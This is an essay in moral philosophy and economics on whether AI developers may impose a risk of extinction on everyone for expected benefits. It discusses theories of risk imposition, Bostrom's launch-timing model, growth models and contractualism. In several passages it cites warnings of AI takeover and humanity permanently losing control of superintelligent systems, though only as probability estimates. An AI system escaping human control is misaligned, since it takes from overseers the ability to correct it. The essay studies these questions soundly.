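# May AI Developers Impose a Small Risk of Death on Everyone for Large Expected Benefits?

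## How imposing a risk can wrong people who are never harmed

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the successors that companies are now building. Some of the people who run or work at those companies believe the technology could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. They build it anyway because they expect very large benefits, including in medicine and economic growth. Nearly all of the people who would die in such a catastrophe have never agreed to the risk.

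Whether the developers may go ahead is a question about risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Philosophers studied the ethics of imposing risks from cars, factories and nuclear reactors long before anyone applied this work to AI. They still disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with imposing a risk of death when everyone survives.

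### The estimates

Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75%. "Really, really badly" could include disasters that most people would survive, so the 25% is not an estimate of extinction. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), as writing a year later that AI "could kill all humans" and putting the chance of this at ">10% within the next decade".

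Other estimates vary more widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports figures of around 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and quotes Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, gives 10% to 20% but adds that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, spoke of a "maybe 20 percent" chance, within a single year, of death, enslavement or collateral damage serious enough to end normal life.

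Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable" and said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026).

People disagree about whether the risk is small. A one-in-ten risk is small only compared with the hoped-for benefits, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that almost nobody would tolerate it from a plane, a drug or a reactor. If LeCun is right, the risk may be very small. These estimates are opinions about different events over different periods, and an argument that works for only one of them is weak.

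### Russian roulette and toast

The philosopher Martin Smith begins *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* with a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. The chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out. Smith holds that the man has still violated the stranger's rights. No amount of pleasure could have justified the act, a bystander could rightly have used force to prevent it, and the state could rightly punish it. Yet if people had a right only against harm, the man would not have violated any of the stranger's rights.

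A right against risk itself would explain how people can be wronged without being harmed, but if it covered every risk, we would violate it constantly in ordinary life. Using a toaster carries a chance, on the order of one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, and driving to work is considerably more likely to kill someone.

Smith gives two cases against the view that people have a right only against high risks. In the first, someone puts one bullet in one of 100,000 revolvers, picks a revolver at random and fires it at a stranger. The chance of killing him is about one in 600,000, which is below a limit of one in 500,000, but the act is still outrageous. In the second, which Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, someone can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. Using the pond gives one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. Using the river gives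 each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance, and the odds are nearly two to one that at least one of them is harmed. A limit set between those two levels of individual risk would forbid using the pond but allow using the river, even though the river is far more likely to result in harm to someone.

An extinction risk differs from the river case because either everyone dies or nobody does, but a limit on the risk to each person hides the size of this risk too. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people would look negligible to each of them, yet the expected death toll is the same as if 8,000 people were certain to die. At the estimates that Hubinger and Hinton give, the risk to each person is already large. Playing Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver carries about a 17% chance of death, which is within Hinton's range. The puzzle about everyday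 risks therefore matters most to people who think the danger from AI is slight.

Good intentions do not excuse an AI company for putting people at risk. McCarthy used intention to distinguish Russian roulette from making toast, since the gunman intends the risk and the cook only foresees it. Smith answers with a man whose toaster is broken and who agrees to play the hundred-thousand-revolver game on a stranger in exchange for a slice of toast. He doesn't want to endanger anybody, but that hardly makes his act better. The purpose of the risk and who benefits from it seem more important.

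### Hansson's right, and what overrides it

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) grants everyone a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions, meaning a right that holds unless a sufficiently strong reason overrides it. The difficulty is identifying such a reason. Hansson rejects probability limits because a tradition that counts even the theft of a pin as a violation has no principled place to set one. He also rejects giving every exposed person a veto, since that would stop nearly everything.

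He then tries out five rules, each of which mends a fault in the one before.

1. A greater benefit justifies a risk. This would let a factory endanger its neighbours so long as the rest of the country gained enough.
2. The benefit must go to the exposed person herself. This would stop all traffic, since a stranger's car journey does nothing for the pedestrian.
3. People may also trade the same risk. Each may endanger the others by driving, because each gains from being free to drive.
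4. They may trade different risks. One person lives beside a factory whose product another uses, and the other way round, so the exposure need only belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.
5. The system must also be fair. Without this, a protected upper class could leave all the dangerous work to a lower class that is only marginally better off than it would be outside society.

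Hansson's preliminary proposal is that one may expose a person to a risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He holds that such a system overrides her right not to be exposed to risk but does not cancel it, so the risk-taker may still owe her something even when the exposure is permissible.

Smith objects that, on views of this kind, a right carries little weight, since a wish for toast can override it. Hansson could give a decent answer. The neighbour's right gives way to a general permission to use toasters, from which the neighbour also benefits, and not to the cook's pleasure. A general permission to play Russian roulette on sleeping people would not benefit those people.

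The first question is whether frontier AI development benefits the people it puts at risk. The developers' best argument is that everybody would gain. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the hope that powerful AI will "raise the quality of life for everyone", with enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development. Someone with an incurable disease might accept a real danger for that. But Hansson's condition concerns each exposed person, so a large total benefit is not enough, and he does not say what to compare the system with. A hurried programme might be good for most people compared with a world without advanced AI, but bad for most of them compared with a slower programme that brought the same cures some years later at lower risk. Christiano's warning suggests the second comparison, because he gave something like a "coin flip" chance of an AI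 takeover if companies build "along the most rapid trajectory". If he is right, a good part of the danger comes from the pace, so developers would need to justify the pace separately.

Reciprocity is harder for the developers to claim. Drivers and pedestrians change places all the time, whereas hardly anyone outside a few companies can expose Amodei or Altman to a comparable danger in return. The developers would die too, and Musk said in 2025 that if AI turned out badly "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". But this is a weak defence, because a coach driver who takes a bend too fast also shares the passengers' danger and isn't excused by it. A better defence uses Hansson's fourth rule, which no longer requires people to exchange the same kind of risk. Everyone benefits from power stations and lorries that endanger strangers, and AI might be another risk in that exchange. However,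 the exchange works because its risks are many and mostly small, so people who lose a little from one activity can make it up through others, which nobody could do after extinction.

AI development has a mixed record on fair distribution. An extinction risk falls on everybody alike, so unlike the risks of coal mining, it does not create Hansson's two classes. The benefits are less even. Anthropic's own data, which Axios described in September 2025, showed AI use spreading unevenly, with wealthier countries and more skilled people more likely to gain. The fairness clause rules out exposing people equally to a risk when they gain unequally from it. Governments could correct this with taxes and transfers, and cheap AI services might narrow the gap without them, but people already bear the risk before any such system exists.

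This suggests that the present arrangement falls short of Hansson's rule, especially on reciprocity, though it doesn't show that frontier AI could never satisfy it. The rule also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A developer who adds up the benefits to humanity has given reasons for the risk in general, but must still give reasons for exposing each particular person to it. Contractualists, who ask whether an act can be justified to each person it affects, take this demand further.

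### What the unharmed person loses

Hansson assumes that people can object to being exposed to a risk. He also considers the opposing view, actualism, on which only outcomes count, and tests it on an engineer who leaves a bridge unreinforced before a single heavy transport, with a 50% chance of collapse. The bridge holds, so actualism implies that she acted rightly. That is hard to believe, and she could not have used the theory to decide what to do beforehand. It would be just as useless to an AI company, which could learn whether it had acted permissibly only by finding out whether everyone died.

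The legal philosopher Stephen Perry argues that risks are not harms, though he thinks that imposing them can still be wrong. Klaus Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012) reconstructs his argument as follows. Suppose a toxin in the air of a workplace gives severe lung disease to the quarter of workers who have certain bodily traits. Each worker either has the traits or lacks them, so the 25% describes the group and what people know about it, and adds nothing to the condition of any one worker. Claire Finkelstein disagrees. She holds that a risk is itself a harm, a "risk-harm", separate from the "outcome-harm" that may follow. In Steigleder's illustration of her view, an airline flies a full plane with known defects, and it makes sense to say that the passengers are already worse off, even if they land safely.

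John Oberdiek agrees with Perry that a risk is not a harm, but he argues that imposing one can wrong people by taking away safe options. Suppose someone sets traps around a walker. She may never step on one, but she can no longer go wherever she likes and stay unhurt. Similarly, if every red car of a certain model explodes in use and the blue ones do not, a buyer loses the option of safely driving a red one. Oberdiek thinks such losses affect people's interest in autonomy, by which he means having a range of acceptable things to do. Steigleder takes this account from a 2009 article by Oberdiek, who later developed his views in the book *Imposing Risk*.

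Oberdiek argues that a risk takes away some of a person's options whether or not she knows about it. He is replying to the objection that a person who doesn't know about the risk loses nothing, because the sleeping stranger wakes up and does exactly what he would have done anyway. Oberdiek's reply seems right as far as it goes, since a person in a locked room is shut in even if she never tries the door.

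Steigleder has two other, stronger objections. First, workers without the vulnerable traits lose no safe option when the toxin enters the air, so Oberdiek cannot explain why exposing *them* was wrong. Second, people who lose options do not always have a grievance. When roadworks leave holes in the pavement, people have to walk round them, but this violates nobody's rights if the holes are visible and fenced. A trap is worse than such a hole because its danger is hidden, which suggests that the danger of injury, rather than the loss of options, explains why setting the trap is wrong.

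Oberdiek's account is harder to apply to a risk that nobody can escape. The walker can steer between the traps and the buyer can choose blue, but if frontier AI threatens everyone, no town or occupation is meaningfully safer than another. Such a risk is better understood as the most complete restriction possible, because it leaves no safe option. Before the risk existed, a person could live out her life without this particular danger, and now she cannot. In another sense the risk restricts nothing, since it is the same whatever she does and gives her no reason to change course, but that reading leaves out the option she has lost. Losing that option explains why a danger one cannot decline is especially galling, though the plainer complaint that the danger is one of death still stands.

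Steigleder argues that imposing a risk on someone can wrong them even if no harm follows. Suppose a man picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, points it at a companion and pulls the trigger. Even if the pistol turns out to be empty and there was never any danger, he wronged the companion, because he had to act on what a reasonable person would assume beforehand. Steigleder concludes that everyone has a right not to face risks of relevant harm from others without sufficient reasons, and also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. Applied to AI, this means that if a powerful system later proves to have been harmless all along, that alone does not clear its makers. They should be judged by the evidence they had at the time, including warnings from their own staff.

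### Disasters that would need explaining

Smith answers the roulette puzzle by changing what "high risk" means. On the usual account, a risk is as high as the probability of the bad outcome. On what he calls the normic account, a risk is higher the less explanation the bad outcome would need. If a toaster burned down the house next door, people would look for an explanation, such as faulty wiring, a gas leak or an owner who slept through the fire. If the gun fires in Russian roulette, the outcome needs no further explanation, even with one bullet among a hundred thousand revolvers, because the bullet had to be somewhere.

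He makes this more exact by ranking possible situations by how normal they are, with the most normal at zero. The abnormality of a harm is the gap in rank between the most normal situations in which someone performs the act and the most normal ones in which the act does the harm. The gap is large for toast but zero for roulette, so the risk in roulette is as high as it can be, whatever the odds. On this proposal, people have a right against acts whose abnormality of harm falls below some threshold. Smith connects this with responsibility by holding that an agent is not fully responsible for a harm that could come about only through some independent failure.

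Smith does not discuss AI, but his proposal would shift the question from how probable a catastrophe is to whether it would need special explanation. According to Axios, Hubinger has said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) under human control, and Christiano has said that "without more robust alignment I expect we will permanently lose control of it". If they are right, loss of control would be one of the normal results of building such a system, and a company could not defend itself by arguing that the probability was 0.1% rather than 10%. If a catastrophe could happen only after several independent and well-tested safeguards had all failed, building the system would be more like making toast. A company could make that defence more easily for a modest, well-understood model than for a superintelligence, which nobody has experience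 of controlling.

The normic test has a serious weakness when used alone, because it can permit a high probability of harm. In a variant of the river case, fences and trespass laws keep people from the water, so any injury would be abnormal, but the chance that somebody gets hurt is still nearly two in three. Smith accepts that dumping the chemical there might not violate anyone's right against risk. An AI company with extensive safeguards could pass the test in the same way even if its own staff put the chance of extinction at one in ten. Smith notes that his right is compatible with a second right against high probabilities of harm, and it would be rash to do without that second right when the danger is this large.

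## Whether the expected benefits outweigh the risk of death

A sufficiently strong reason overrides a person's right not to be put at risk, and supporters of rapid AI development most often cite the number of people it could save.

### What a year of delay costs

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Matthew Barnett argues more soberly for speeding AI up, mainly because faster medical progress and greater prosperity could help billions of people alive today.

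About 170,000 people die every day, according to Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's eight billion people. Suppose AI would end all those deaths at once. Delaying it by a year would then let about 0.8% of the people now alive die, while extinction would kill all of them. Counting only people now alive, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.2%, to save as many lives in expectation as it loses. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a cut of 0.08 points would be enough.

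Delay does some harm, but the harm from a one-year delay is small compared with a one-in-ten risk of extinction. A longer delay is harder to justify. To be worthwhile, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by roughly eight percentage points, which is impossible if the risk is only 5% to begin with.

The word "murder" does not fit waiting, because people who wait do not impose deaths from ageing on anyone. A factory that gives its neighbours cancer has killed people, but a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure has not. Accelerationists can answer that someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head does harm the patient, and that a government ban on AI development is more like stopping the operation than like retiring.

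This is a fair point about bans, but the surgeon endangers only the patient. If the operation had a one-in-ten chance of blowing up the hospital, stopping it would not wrong the patient. Whether a ban wrongs the sick therefore depends on whether the developers were entitled to impose the risk, which is the question at issue. A company that slows down voluntarily is like the scientist. The deaths are still a reason to hurry, but a company that takes time to make its product safer does not murder the people who die in the meantime.

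### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, the condition being ordinary mortality. His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have on average 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

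(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. If success would bring only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit falls to 33%.

Hardly anybody proposes never building the technology, so his model of timing matters more. Before launch, people die at a constant rate m₀ of one in 40 a year (2.5%). After a successful launch the rate, m₁, is one in 1,400 (0.07%). Safety work meanwhile shrinks the risk of catastrophe at a rate r. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer but costs some people the long life they would have had after a success. His formula implies that the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

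(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Suppose the risk starts at 20%, the top of Hinton's range, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that r is about 0.105. Under the formula, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%, which takes about eight months. If the risk started at 10%, it would be best to launch at once. The best wait is short when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and progress is somewhere in between.

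These waits are too short, because people do not die at a constant rate. A rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it is about three times the current death rate, because most people alive today will die decades from now. Whether to wait one more year depends on the share of people who will die in that year. If the death rate is 0.8% or 0.9% instead of 2.5%, the best launch risk in the example drops from 19% to about 7%, and the best wait grows from eight months to about ten years. Even a risk that started at 10% would justify waiting three or four years.

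With realistic death rates, Bostrom's own method therefore favors waiting at the level of risk Hubinger gives, provided that safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. Nobody knows whether it does. If it removed only 2% of the risk each year, launching immediately would be best even at a risk of 20%.

Bostrom adds several refinements:

- **Discounting.** If people care less about years that are further away, the distant centuries of life count for little and the best launch date moves later. A discount rate of 3% a year lengthens the original eight-month wait to more than two and a half years. It also cuts the 97% limit in the now-or-never choice to about 44%, so that famous-looking number depends on valuing a year of life in the 33rd century as highly as next year.
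- **Quality of life.** If life after a successful launch is much better as well as longer, the best date moves earlier. The effect soon levels off, because once the prize is large enough the main concern is living to collect it.
- **Risk aversion.** Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, as Bostrom points out. Allowing for this moves the date later, though not by much, since he uses a mild degree of risk aversion taken from health economics. On the standard formula, a person with 40 years left and that degree of risk aversion would flip a coin between death and about 102 more years. Many people would surely refuse.
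- **Priority to the worst-off.** People who are poor, sick or old have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight moves the date earlier (and sets them against the young and healthy).

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can work with the finished system. If he had to draw advice from his results, it would be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. A developer who cites Bostrom in favour of speed has to accept the pause too. But he observes that the leading companies are only a few months apart, which leaves little time for any of them to pause alone.

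### Whose interests the model counts

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people alive today, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He warns that a badly designed pause could push AI development into secret military programmes or less careful countries.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusion as the output of a calculation while readers take it as advice. Häggström also objects that the calculation leaves out what people want. Many care about future generations, and if asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, most would find the question bizarre rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Overriding such preferences for people's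 own good is paternalism, and Häggström adds that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

In replies to critics, Bostrom has said that life expectancy rises if the risk is below 97%, but that he does not call a 97% risk acceptable. He does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality. He thinks it is worth working out what each part implies, and his earlier papers did this for the view that counts future people. He also points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live in the distant future.

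That is a reasonable defence of writing the paper, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to rely on the result, because the developer has to take everything into account. Even a little concern for the future changes the answer. If the loss of all later generations counts only as much as another eight billion deaths, the break-even point for a year's delay halves, from 0.8 percentage points to 0.4.

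Another objection draws on a footnote where Bostrom says the risk in his model could also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. The now-or-never calculation therefore gives the same result for a 97% chance of extinction as for a scheme that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% about 1,400 years each. Nearly everyone would call that scheme monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all whether humanity continues should prefer it to the 97% chance of extinction, since the survivors could rebuild.

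Bostrom has answered that killing people may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. A government that declines to ban AI may be able to rely on the first answer. The companies can rely on it much less, because they are building the dangerous technology rather than merely allowing it. The first answer is also hard to reconcile with the claim that delay is murder. If killing is worse than letting die, letting people die of old age for another year is easier to justify than imposing a risk of extinction on them.

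### Counting wealth instead of years

Economists have asked a similar question about growth, with very different results. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between two futures. In one, AI never takes over the important decisions and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over, and either everyone dies immediately or consumption grows by 30% a year. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year. The risk the planner accepts depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

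| θ | Highest risk of immediate extinction the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | About 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner consider a θ of 1.5 realistic, so 0.28% is their main result. (One passage of the paper has 0.0028%, but the table and the closing discussion both give 0.28%.) When θ is above 1, the value of consumption has an upper limit, however wealthy people become, and a planner near that limit has little reason to gamble.

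The acceptable risk depends heavily on how close people already are to that ceiling. The model measures consumption in multiples of a subsistence level at which life has zero value, and the published results fit only if people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At θ = 1.5, they would already have 99.5% of all the welfare that wealth could bring, which seems implausible for many of the world's poor. If people consumed 100 times the subsistence level instead, the acceptable risk under the same formula would be about 6%. The 0.28% is therefore no firmer than Bostrom's 97%, and Growiec and Prettner warn that economists have little experience of applying such formulas to extinction.

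The disagreement comes largely from which benefits the models include. In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, which Bostrom summarises, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer is again highly sensitive to how fast extra consumption loses its value, but the planner tolerates much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. A second car adds less to life than the first, and a rich person has more to lose by dying, whereas extra decades of healthy life may remain valuable. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends much more on longevity than on wealth, and a developer who expects AI to bring mostly growth cannot rely on Bostrom's numbers.

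Growiec and Prettner find that at θ = 1 a planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction, but would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance. Expected benefits that outweigh the risk therefore do not excuse a developer for omitting precautions that would reduce it.

### Future people and tiny probabilities

On the longtermist view, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future, extinction would mean the loss of many more than eight billion lives. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses what he calls a conservative estimate, from Bostrom, that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. On this estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 10 billion expected deaths instead of 8,000. A year's delay would then be justified, despite the 62 million lives lost, even if it cut the risk of extinction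 by only one in a hundred million.

Longtermists would not necessarily want to wait forever, because other things could also end humanity. Toby Ord's estimates, as Growiec and Prettner report them, put the risk by 2100 at about one in six, with about ten percentage points coming from AI. That leaves slightly under 0.1% a year for everything else. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, this figure replaces the ordinary death rate in Bostrom's formula. If a successful AI would remove all the other dangers, and safety work still removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to just under 1%. Starting from 20%, that would take about 30 years.

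Barnett replies that people can rarely predict the very long-term effects of their actions, and that nobody debating a war or a housing rule would accept terrible harm now for the sake of the distant future. But extinction is an exception, because we can predict with some confidence that it would leave no human descendants. A better reply is that machines might carry on some kind of civilisation after us, so less would be lost than if an asteroid wiped us out. How reassuring this is depends on what the machines would be like, and few of the people facing extinction would think it reason enough to accept the risk.

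The more serious problem with the longtermist calculation is fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous outcome outweigh any certain, ordinary good. Some estimates of the future population assume that people will settle other galaxies, and are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a global catastrophe yields trillions of expected deaths. Häggström points out that crossing a street probably has a greater chance than that of causing one, so anyone who took the calculation literally could never leave the house. He is unwilling to forbid even a one-in-a-million risk because of the expected deaths alone.

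None of this helps a developer who puts the risk at 1% or more. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people already alive, and a 25% chance means two billion. People insure their houses and refuse operations over smaller risks. A rule for ignoring very small probabilities might reasonably exclude one in a billion, but ignoring one in a hundred would make most safety work pointless. Because the probabilities are not tiny and the expected deaths are high even without counting future people, Häggström now regards longtermism as an unnecessary detour in arguing about AI. Small risks also add up over repeated releases. At 2% each (Scott Aaronson's proposed limit for AI development as a whole), extinction would become more likely than survival after 35 releases.

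The case for building AI can also be fanatical. In the version of the model with θ = 0.7, endless rapid growth produces infinite welfare, so the planner accepts any risk short of certainty. Such a planner would give up a safe and prosperous world for a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. Anyone who dismisses the longtermist sum as fanatical should dismiss this calculation too.

### Precaution, with a risk on both sides

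The precautionary principle avoids weighing such large benefits. Its versions are often too vague to test, but a precise one might forbid any course of action with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, whatever its expected benefits. By most estimates from AI leaders, this version forbids building superintelligence. It also forbids not building it, because the other dangers, at slightly under 0.1% a year, pass one in a thousand within two years. This version is therefore useless, since it rules out every option.

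The obvious fix is to choose the option with the lowest total chance of irreversible catastrophe, including the dangers of inaction. Suppose that launching now carries a 10% risk, that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and that other dangers add not quite 1% over ten years. Launching after ten years would then carry a risk of about 3.5%, for a total of a little over 4%, so waiting is much safer than launching now. Never building AI would also be safer than launching now over any period shorter than about 120 years, which is how long the other dangers would take to add up to 10%.

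Waiting might be more dangerous than this. Bostrom expects that AI systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make biological weapons or help to trigger a major war, and a pause would prolong that danger. If the other dangers rose to 1% a year, a ten-year wait would be worse than launching now, and only a wait of a year or so would help. Precaution alone therefore does not settle whether to wait. If the risk from launching is 10% and safety work is reducing it by a tenth each year, a developer who claims that an immediate launch is the cautious choice would need to show that the other dangers are more than ten times as great as Ord's figures suggest.

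## Whether the risk can be justified to each person, and whether victims could be compensated

Calculating expected lives or years means weighing one person's death against other people's gains. Contractualists reject this because they think an act must be justified to each person separately. In the best-known version, by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it.

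### Why contractualists do not add up benefits

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Under contractualism, a person can object to a principle only because of what it does to someone in her own position, so the ten million cannot combine their complaints. Bob would lose his life, while the strongest complaint on the other side is one person's slight discomfort. Killing Bob is therefore wrong, however many people it would spare.

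The usual reason for this rule is that no one feels the combined pain of several people. If two people each have a toothache, neither feels the pain of both.

The rule removes much of the usual case for AI and much of the usual case against it. A modest rise in income for eight billion people counts as a modest rise for one person, which could hardly justify a serious risk to anyone's life. Similarly, eight billion deaths give no one a stronger complaint than a single death would, and the 10¹⁶ people who might live in the future do not strengthen each other's complaints. The number of people affected matters at most as a tie-breaker, when the strongest complaints on both sides are equal.

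### Complaints before and after the outcome

Hardly any act is certain to hurt someone, so contractualists need a way to measure complaints about risk. In *Contractualism and risk imposition*, Lenman (2008) thinks they are well placed to explain why people may accept a risk of harms that nobody could justifiably inflict on them directly. Under one principle he considers, an action is judged by the aims it is consistent with, whatever the agent actually intends. Careful driving is consistent with aiming to hurt nobody, but firing a revolver at a stranger isn't, even if the gunman's actual goal is harmless. An AI company might pass this test if it had a credible plan for controlling its systems, but would struggle to pass if it built superintelligence without one.

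Contractualists also disagree about when to judge a complaint. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) explores this with a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes the options:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and an independent 0.1% chance of death.
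- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for 1,000 others, whom the doctors can already name.

Contractualists agree that Vaccine 1 is better than Vaccine 3, because under Vaccine 3 each of the 1,000 children would lose her life to save other children's legs. They disagree about Vaccine 2, under which the risk to each child is small but about 1,000 children will almost certainly die.

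Ex post contractualists judge the risk by the complaints of those who would end up harmed. Some child will die under Vaccine 2, and they give that child's complaint full weight even though nobody knows who it will be, so they choose Vaccine 1. Ex ante contractualists judge by each child's prospects before the outcome is known and choose Vaccine 2. Frick asks what a guardian who cared only about one child, Ann, would choose. In Rüger's version of the argument, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives Ann 8, and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99. The same is true of every child, so doctors who choose Vaccine 2 can tell each family that they did what was best for its child. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but later changed his position, crediting Frick.

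The main objection to ex post contractualism is that it forbids too much. Suppose ten million people live under flight paths, never fly, and each have a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling aircraft parts. Somebody will almost certainly be injured, and that injury is worse than any one traveller's loss of a flight, so ex post contractualism would forbid all flights. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that such principles work only for a few odd cases and would "rule out all action" if applied to ordinary risky conduct.

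Ex ante contractualism has the opposite problem, as Rüger shows with a villain who puts 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will shoot either the one weak box, killing the person inside, or the 25 strong boxes, whose cracking glass will leave those hostages with a minor disfigurement. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, ex ante contractualists must save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak one, and shooting it gives all of them slightly better prospects (9.62 out of 10, against 9.52). Ex ante contractualists would therefore let the villain kill whoever is inside. It is hard to see why not knowing who is in the weak box should make it permissible to let that person die.

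*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) proposes discounting complaints by objective risk rather than by the risk given what people know. In the hostage case, someone is already in the weak box, so that person's objective risk is 100%. The proposal handles this case well but is less useful for AI. If training has already fixed whether a system will turn against people, the objective risk from releasing it is either 0 or 100%, and the developer does not know which.

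### Extinction has no statistical victims

In the vaccine case, the children's risks are independent, so a small risk to each makes some deaths nearly certain. An extinction risk is fully correlated, meaning either everyone dies or no one does. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) examines how this correlation affects people's complaints.

In her example, a philanthropist named Arthur can pay either for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or for AI security research. A country of 100 million people has a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and the research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives in expectation. If the risks were independent, Arthur could tell the ten patients that he expected about 50 more people to die without the research. He can't say this when the risk is correlated, because almost certainly nobody will die,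 and otherwise all 100 million will.

Ex post contractualists discount a complaint by the chance that it will not arise. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, gives the example of five people, exactly one of whom has a 60% chance of falling fatally ill without a vaccine. The person who would die has a complaint of death, discounted by 40%. Arthur's research reduces the probability of harm to 100 million people by only five in ten million, so each of them has a complaint discounted by 99.99995%. Compared one at a time, these complaints are far weaker than those of the ten patients he could treat instead. The ex post view therefore agrees with the ex ante view that Arthur must treat the patients.

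Curran writes about whom to help, but her point about correlation also applies to imposing risks. If eight billion people each faced an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, about 8,000 would die, and ex post contractualists would give each victim's complaint full weight. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction will almost certainly kill nobody. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only if the chance that somebody suffers it is close to one, and he allows the harm to be discounted when the chance is lower. So an activity that is sure to kill one bystander could be harder to justify than a gamble with everybody's lives. This implication is hard to accept, and it is a better reason to doubt the theory than to take the gamble.

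Contractualism can favour haste even when the risk is large. Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, but a woman who will otherwise die that year has a 5% chance of being saved by AI if there is no delay. Her complaint against delay is stronger than anyone else's complaint against haste, since delay would make each of them only one percentage point safer. Contractualism would therefore favour haste, even though delay would save 80 million lives in expectation and, if everyone who dies in a year had the same 5% chance, lose about three million.

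Some contractualists and their allies avoid this result by adding up complaints that are strong enough to be "relevant" to the strongest one. Curran tests relevance with a case in which a man must cross a road to help a choking child, despite a tiny risk of being hit. Complaints about tiny risks are therefore irrelevant when someone else is likely to die. But nobody has to accept a 1% risk of death to give a stranger a 5% chance of life, so by Curran's test the complaints of the eight billion are relevant here. Together they far outweigh the complaints of the sick.

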